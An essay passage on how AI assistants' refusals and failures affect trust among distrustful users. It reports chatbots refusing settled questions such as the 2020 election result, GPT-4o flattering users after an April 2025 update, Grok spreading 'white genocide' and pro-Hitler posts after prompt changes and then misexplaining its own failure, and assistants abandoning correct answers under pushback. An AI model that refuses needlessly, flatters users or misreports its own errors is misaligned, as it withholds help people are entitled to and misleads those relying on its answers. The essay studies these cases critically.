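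There was a reasonable case for the policy itself. If an assistant with the error rate that Forum AI found refused every election question, it would withhold about 64 error-free answers for every 36 with errors. Refusing would do less harm than answering only if being misled were more than about 1.8 times as bad as getting no answer, which it could easily be when someone asks where or when to vote.

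But the calculation assumes that users who are refused don't then find worse information elsewhere. In NPR's test, ordinary search results left more falsehoods uncorrected than chatbots did.

The policy was harder to defend on settled questions. In June 2024, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot would not say who won the 2020 presidential election. Someone who suspected fraud could easily have taken this as another sign of a cover-up. Refusing to discuss the subject also prevents the kind of conversation that reduced belief in fraud claims in Hopkins and colleagues' study.

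OpenAI took a narrower approach in 2024. When Americans asked ChatGPT how to vote, it directed them to CanIVote.org, a site run by the association of state officials, most of whom oversee elections. This is sensible for most voters, because rules change and the officials know the current ones. But a voter who thinks those officials rig elections may ignore the site and miss a deadline. An assistant could give her the deadline along with the link, and mention that both parties' local offices can confirm it.

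### One question and three answers

Suppose the mother who distrusts her health agency asks how much vitamin A to give her healthy son so he won't need the measles vaccine. Vitamin A does not prevent measles. Doctors do give high doses to children who already have the disease, but only briefly, because too much can damage the liver.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant for the dose of something she plans to use instead of a vaccine. If the assistant says only that it can't help, it says nothing false, but it withholds its reason and the fact she most needs, which is that her plan won't work. She could still find a dose on a forum, without any warning. She will very likely dismiss the refusal, because it fits her belief that the authorities suppress alternatives to vaccines.

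If the assistant complies in part and explains why, it tells her that vitamin A won't protect her son, what doctors use it for and how it can harm him. It says openly that it is leaving out the treatment dose because that dose is unsafe as a daily supplement, and that a pharmacist or paediatrician can discuss it with her. She may resent the omission, but she has learned why the plan is dangerous and can check each claim.

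A full answer gives her the same explanation plus the treatment dose. It is also honest, and it is the answer she is least likely to dismiss. Its safety depends on how she uses the dose, because giving it to her son every day could make him seriously ill. But medical guidelines publish the dose, and if she is going to look it up anyway, she is better off seeing it beside a warning.

Partial compliance seems slightly better here, because she has said she wants to use the vitamin for something it can't do. If her son had measles and a hospital had sent him home with capsules, she would need the full answer to spot a mistake. Most questions that divide distrustful people from institutions involve no dangerous detail. An assistant has no safety reason to withhold anything about a vaccine's side effects or how officials count votes.

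### When a firm refusal is right

An assistant should refuse some requests regardless of the effect on trust. Suppose a million people ask it how to make a virus spread more easily, and all but one are students or merely curious. If each of them loses an hour because of the refusal, the total is about 114 years, or less than two human lifetimes. Refusing everyone would be worth that lost time if it stopped the one remaining person from killing even a few people.

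General answers can be unsafe too, because someone can piece together a method from several of them. A model may also misjudge how much detail is safe. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5 on questions about biological risks and found that 14.7% of its unsafe answers could do moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI's policy therefore still requires the model to refuse when someone states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information requested would otherwise be acceptable.

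An assistant can refuse firmly without accusing anyone. It can say that it doesn't give anyone the kind of instructions the user requested, and name the company that made the rule. If the company publishes its list of forbidden subjects, an organisation that the user trusts can ask about them from different accounts and check whether the rule applies to everyone. If it does, the user has some evidence that the refusal was not aimed at people like them.

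Nobody yet knows which kind of refusal distrustful people would accept. Zheng and colleagues' participants were not a balanced sample of Americans, and they were acting out someone else's reasons for asking. The published ratings are also not broken down by trust in institutions. A better experiment would recruit people with different levels of institutional trust, let them ask their own questions, and vary both the refusal and the reason given for it. It would then record where they went after the refusal and whether they believed the assistant's next answer. A full explanation might work best for people who fear concealment but seem patronising to people who are used to contempt.

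## Repairing trust after the GPT-4o and Grok failures

An explanation matters even more after an assistant has plainly failed. *Trust repair* is what a party does to restore trust after a failure, such as apologising, explaining or accepting outside checks. OpenAI and xAI attempted it in 2025, OpenAI after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and xAI after Grok posted racist claims on X. By then psychologists had spent two decades studying which responses restore trust, though mostly trust between people.

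### Apology and denial

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 students on business courses a filmed job interview with an accountant. The recruiter mentions a complaint that the accountant, in her last job, filed a tax return understating a client's income. Half the students heard that she didn't know the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. The other half heard that she did it on purpose, a failure of integrity. She then either apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

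In a second experiment, another 444 students also read a ruling by a state board that found her guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings out of 7.

| Accusation and response | Her integrity, truth unknown | Likelihood of hiring her, truth unknown | Her integrity, found guilty | Likelihood of hiring her, found guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence, apology | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.21 |
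| Incompetence, denial | 4.27 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Dishonesty, apology | 2.73 | 3.57 | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Dishonesty, denial | 4.39 | 4.45 | 2.72 | 2.82 |

While the truth was unknown, apologising worked better against accusations of incompetence, and denying worked better against accusations of dishonesty. Kim and colleagues attribute this to what people infer from a single act. Competent people sometimes make mistakes, so admitting one does little damage, and the promise to improve is believable. But people assume that only a dishonest person cheats, so someone who admits to cheating even once struggles to regain trust.

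The board's ruling changed this less than it should have. Students who learned that she had cheated and then lied about it thought her no less honest than if she had confessed. But they were much less willing to hire the liar (2.82 against 4.07), so Kim and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that people barely penalise a false denial.

None of this made the accountant any more trustworthy, because she had filed the same return in every version and only the script differed. A denial is weak evidence of innocence, since guilty people deny things too. Suppose half of the people accused of cheating are guilty, and that 95% of the innocent and 85% of the guilty deny it. A denial should then lower the estimated chance of guilt only from 50% to 47%. If it restores much more trust than that, the extra trust is unwarranted.

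In two further experiments, *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found that declining to comment was a poor response to either kind of accusation, since it neither disputes guilt nor promises improvement. An apology may also help later. *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* reports that after people received good news about a job candidate, they were more willing to take a risk on her if she had apologised for an earlier breach of trust than if she had denied it (5.29 against 4.41).

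### Apologies from machines

People respond to a chatbot's words of apology even though it is debatable whether a chatbot can apologise at all. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) mentions the objection that a chatbot arguably cannot hold beliefs or form intentions, both of which an apology seems to require.

Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil. Trust averaged 5.35 out of 7 at the start and fell to 3.19 after the doctor gave advice that clashed with what participants already knew. The doctor then blamed either its own inaccurate information or the patient for sharing too little. It also offered either comfort or detailed guidance, with or without a human-like picture. Trust rose to 3.88 on average, recovering about a third of the loss.

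Taking the blame worked slightly better overall. But the most successful of the eight versions, at 4.38, had a human face, comforted the patient and blamed them for the mistake. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI doctors need not always take full responsibility, which is reasonable if the patient really did leave something out. In the experiment, though, the same bad advice came before every explanation, so the explanations restored trust whether or not they were true. A company that chose its explanations by how well they restored trust would sometimes blame patients for its own errors.

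*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) compared three sources of correction for a chatbot's false claim. The 120 participants chatted with a friendly bot named Drew about their day and favourite food. Drew then told them something false, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction later came from Drew itself, a web page or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

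| Who corrected the error | Fall in belief (7-point scale) | Drew's trustworthiness (out of 7) | Drew's expertise (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |

All three corrected the belief about equally well, but Drew ended up with more credibility when it corrected itself. Some of that extra trust is deserved, because a source that catches its own errors is more reliable than one that doesn't. But some of it is undeserved, as when one participant took the correction as a sign that Drew learns and updates its sources. The researchers had scripted both the mistake and the correction. They also didn't measure trust before the mistake, so the results can't show whether Drew lost credibility despite correcting itself.

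Sen and Lee advise designers not to leave corrections to outsiders, and to build rapport first so that corrections carry more weight. This advice suits a company that wants to protect its chatbot's reputation. For users, however, an outside correction fixed the error just as well, and a fall in trust after a real error may be warranted. Rapport can also make people more suspicious. One participant in the Dr. Kerry group decided that Drew had been so friendly in order to hide an intention to lie. People who expect to be deceived would probably reach that conclusion more often.

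*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes findings that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as a robot's failures accumulate. Work cited in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) found that a robot that promises to do better and then fails again loses more trust than one that made no response to its failure. In an experiment in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's apology made people feel better about working with it but only partly restored their belief in its reliability. Showing an improvement seems to work better than announcing one. Sen and Lee cite robot research in which trust rose above its starting level once people saw that the robot had actually improved.

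### The flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

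OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, within days. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin". In the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user complained that the post sidestepped the main issue, which they saw as manipulation.

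OpenAI's second explanation, on 2 May, was much more informative. The update had added a reward signal to the model's training, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. None of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users went well, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

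The GPT-4o failure was mainly one of competence, since OpenAI lacked a test it needed and misread the evidence it had. A suspicious person could call it a failure of integrity, because OpenAI overrode its testers in favour of a version that users liked, and popularity is good for business. OpenAI's statement can't rule that out. But OpenAI volunteered the damaging fact that it overrode its testers, which is a reason to give the rest of its account some credit.

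### Grok's two failures

On 14 May 2025, Grok's replies on X began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa when people had asked about something else, such as business software. VentureBeat reports that journalists, courts and human rights groups dispute the claim that white farmers there face genocide, and that Musk had promoted similar rhetoric. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not say who made the change or what the new wording was.

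Someone had deliberately used an assistant to push a political message without telling its users, which is a failure of integrity. xAI's reply resembles the accountant's denial. The company admitted that the event had happened and its review process had failed, but attributed the intent to an unnamed person acting against its rules. This may well be true, but xAI had given a similar explanation before. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

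The second failure began on the night of 7 July, when xAI changed some of the code that feeds Grok's account on X. The change stayed active for 16 hours, during which Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and, in a post quoted by CBS News, recommended Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate".

The explanations kept changing. PolitiFact, which asked xAI for comment and got no response, reported that Grok's output that evening attributed the failure to "an earlier model iteration". The next day, Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please users and too easy to manipulate. By 12 July, xAI was attributing the failure to the code change, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. If so, Grok's explanation was wrong. An assistant's explanation of its own failure may be no more reliable than the answer it is explaining.

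xAI's apology, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces, was for "the horrific behavior that many experienced". The company's longer account, quoted by Willison, traced the posts to particular instructions. These had told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should be engaging. When a thread contained hate speech, Grok therefore added to it.

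*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* treats errors by algorithms as usually failures of competence. That description fits a miscalculation better than it fits Grok's praise of Hitler. There is no evidence that xAI wanted that result, so the company mostly failed to foresee or test what its instructions would do. But somebody had chosen to make Grok offensive and engaging. As with the tax return, the same event can be read as incompetence or as something worse, and a phrase like "code path" encourages the more forgivable reading.

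### What outsiders could check

| | ChatGPT, April 2025 | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company admitted | It had no release test for sycophancy and overrode its testers' doubts | Somebody had got round its review of prompt changes | Its instructions had led Grok to reinforce hate speech |
| What it changed or promised | Restored the old model; promised sycophancy tests, a power to block releases over behaviour, and notice of even subtle updates | Published Grok's prompts; promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring | Removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt |
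| What outsiders could check | Whether ChatGPT still flattered them, and whether OpenAI announced later updates | The published prompts, but not who had made the change | The new prompt, but not whether Grok was really using it |

xAI's publication of its prompts was the most useful of these measures, because it gave outsiders something to compare with the company's later statements. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, did so in July and found a discrepancy. The line about offending the politically correct, which xAI blamed for the Hitler posts, appeared nowhere in the published history. Anyone who had relied on that record to know what Grok's instructions were would have been misled.

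The gap may have been an accident. xAI described the faulty instructions as "deprecated code", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Willison noted that the company was updating the public record by hand, and he proposed publishing new prompts there automatically. An independent auditor with access to the running system could also confirm that the published prompts were the ones in use.

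The record was more helpful a few days later, when Grok 4, a new model, was searching for Musk's views when people asked for its opinion. xAI changed the prompt and shared the details, and Willison could point to a new line telling Grok to rely on its "independent analysis". That line is more useful than an apology to someone who suspects that Grok speaks for Musk.

OpenAI gave a fuller account of its failure than xAI did, but outsiders could check less of it. They could not see the weights on the reward signals, the results of the user trial or the testers' comments. OpenAI's promise to block a release over bad behaviour is especially hard to verify, because the public never sees a blocked release.

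No published survey appears to have measured trust in ChatGPT or Grok shortly before and after these failures, so it is unclear how much trust either company lost or regained. People were still asking Grok to check posts in early 2026, but they may have used it because it was convenient, or never heard about the Hitler posts. The complaint on OpenAI's forum shows only that one person rejected the explanation.

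### Why approval is a poor guide to repair

Without such a survey, a company might judge its repairs by whether users like the new version. OpenAI made that mistake with the update itself, and newer experiments suggest it would be easy to repeat.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers then had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more candid model. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends.

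In the paper's 2025 preprint, participants also rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher, and had more confidence in the ability and integrity of the model that had misled them. Flattery therefore raised the two kinds of confidence that an apology or a denial is supposed to restore, while the advice got worse.

In its first explanation, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but that may help less than it sounds. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. When given a choice, most people preferred the sycophantic model because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. After three weeks, users were nearly as likely to take personal problems to the sycophantic model as to close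 friends and family. A patient whose doctors have dismissed her might find such a model especially attractive, though the studies did not look at this.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four assistants by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. They had 200 people each discuss policies such as a four-day week with one of the assistants, and 198 others get help with emails. Separately, they tested how often each assistant answered factual questions correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly pushed for a different answer.

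| Instructions to the assistant | Accuracy under pressure | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary model |
| None (the ordinary model) | 59.6% | – |
| Agree with and validate the user | 8.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary model |

Extra flattery therefore brought the assistant no measurable benefit, while candour reduced trust in it somewhat. One reason may be that the ordinary model was already sycophantic. It sided with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one test, a year and a half after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. The participants also had little chance to notice differences in accuracy, because they were discussing opinions and emails, not facts. They might have valued the more accurate assistant if they had caught the others agreeing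 with a mistake they could check.

To find out whether a repair has worked, a company should therefore measure the fault directly. For sycophancy, it could test how often the model abandons a correct answer under pressure and publish the result for each new version. Approval is still useful for predicting whether people will use the assistant at all.

### Correcting a mistake within a conversation

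An assistant can't publish its code or reform its maker during a conversation, but it can control how it corrects itself. It should first work out whether it made a mistake. When a user objects without giving new evidence, many assistants wrongly apologise and change a correct answer. Users then can't rely on real corrections, because they can't tell them apart from giving in. In Kim and colleagues' second experiment, an accountant whom a board cleared of cheating was rated lower for integrity if she had apologised (3.39 out of 7) than if she had denied it (5.30).

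Suppose the assistant really is wrong, as in the opening example when it told the mother to go ahead with her son's second vaccine dose despite his reaction to the first. If it notices its mistake later in the conversation, it could write:

"I was wrong to tell you to go ahead on Thursday. You said your son had a severe allergic reaction to his first dose, and that is a standard medical reason not to give a second. He shouldn't have it unless a doctor who knows about the reaction has looked into it and says it is safe. The vaccine's official leaflet covers allergic reactions, so you can check this without relying on me. I don't know why I missed it. Measles is more dangerous than the vaccine for children in general, and that rests on separate evidence, but it doesn't settle what is right for your son."

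The correction opens with the error because her son's safety depends on it, and because an admission buried in the third paragraph would look like an attempt to hide the error. The assistant doesn't invent a cause, as Grok apparently did, or suggest that she should have mentioned the allergy more clearly. It also doesn't promise that this won't happen again, because it has no way of keeping that promise, and the robot experiments suggest that breaking it would damage trust more than not making it.

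She is more likely to doubt the sentence about measles in general than any other. Leaving it out would be easier, but she might then conclude that everything the assistant told her about the vaccine was false, and go from trusting the assistant too much to dismissing it. The official leaflet may help, since its warning comes from the establishment she thinks conceals such things.

She might still ask whether somebody told the assistant to promote the vaccine. A flat denial would be worth little, for the same reason the accountant's was. The assistant can tell her about any relevant instructions it can see in the conversation, but it should add that it can't inspect its own training and so can't rule out a bias. It can also suggest asking a pharmacist and another company's assistant the same question.

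She will probably trust the assistant less after this, and on decisions about her son's allergy she should.
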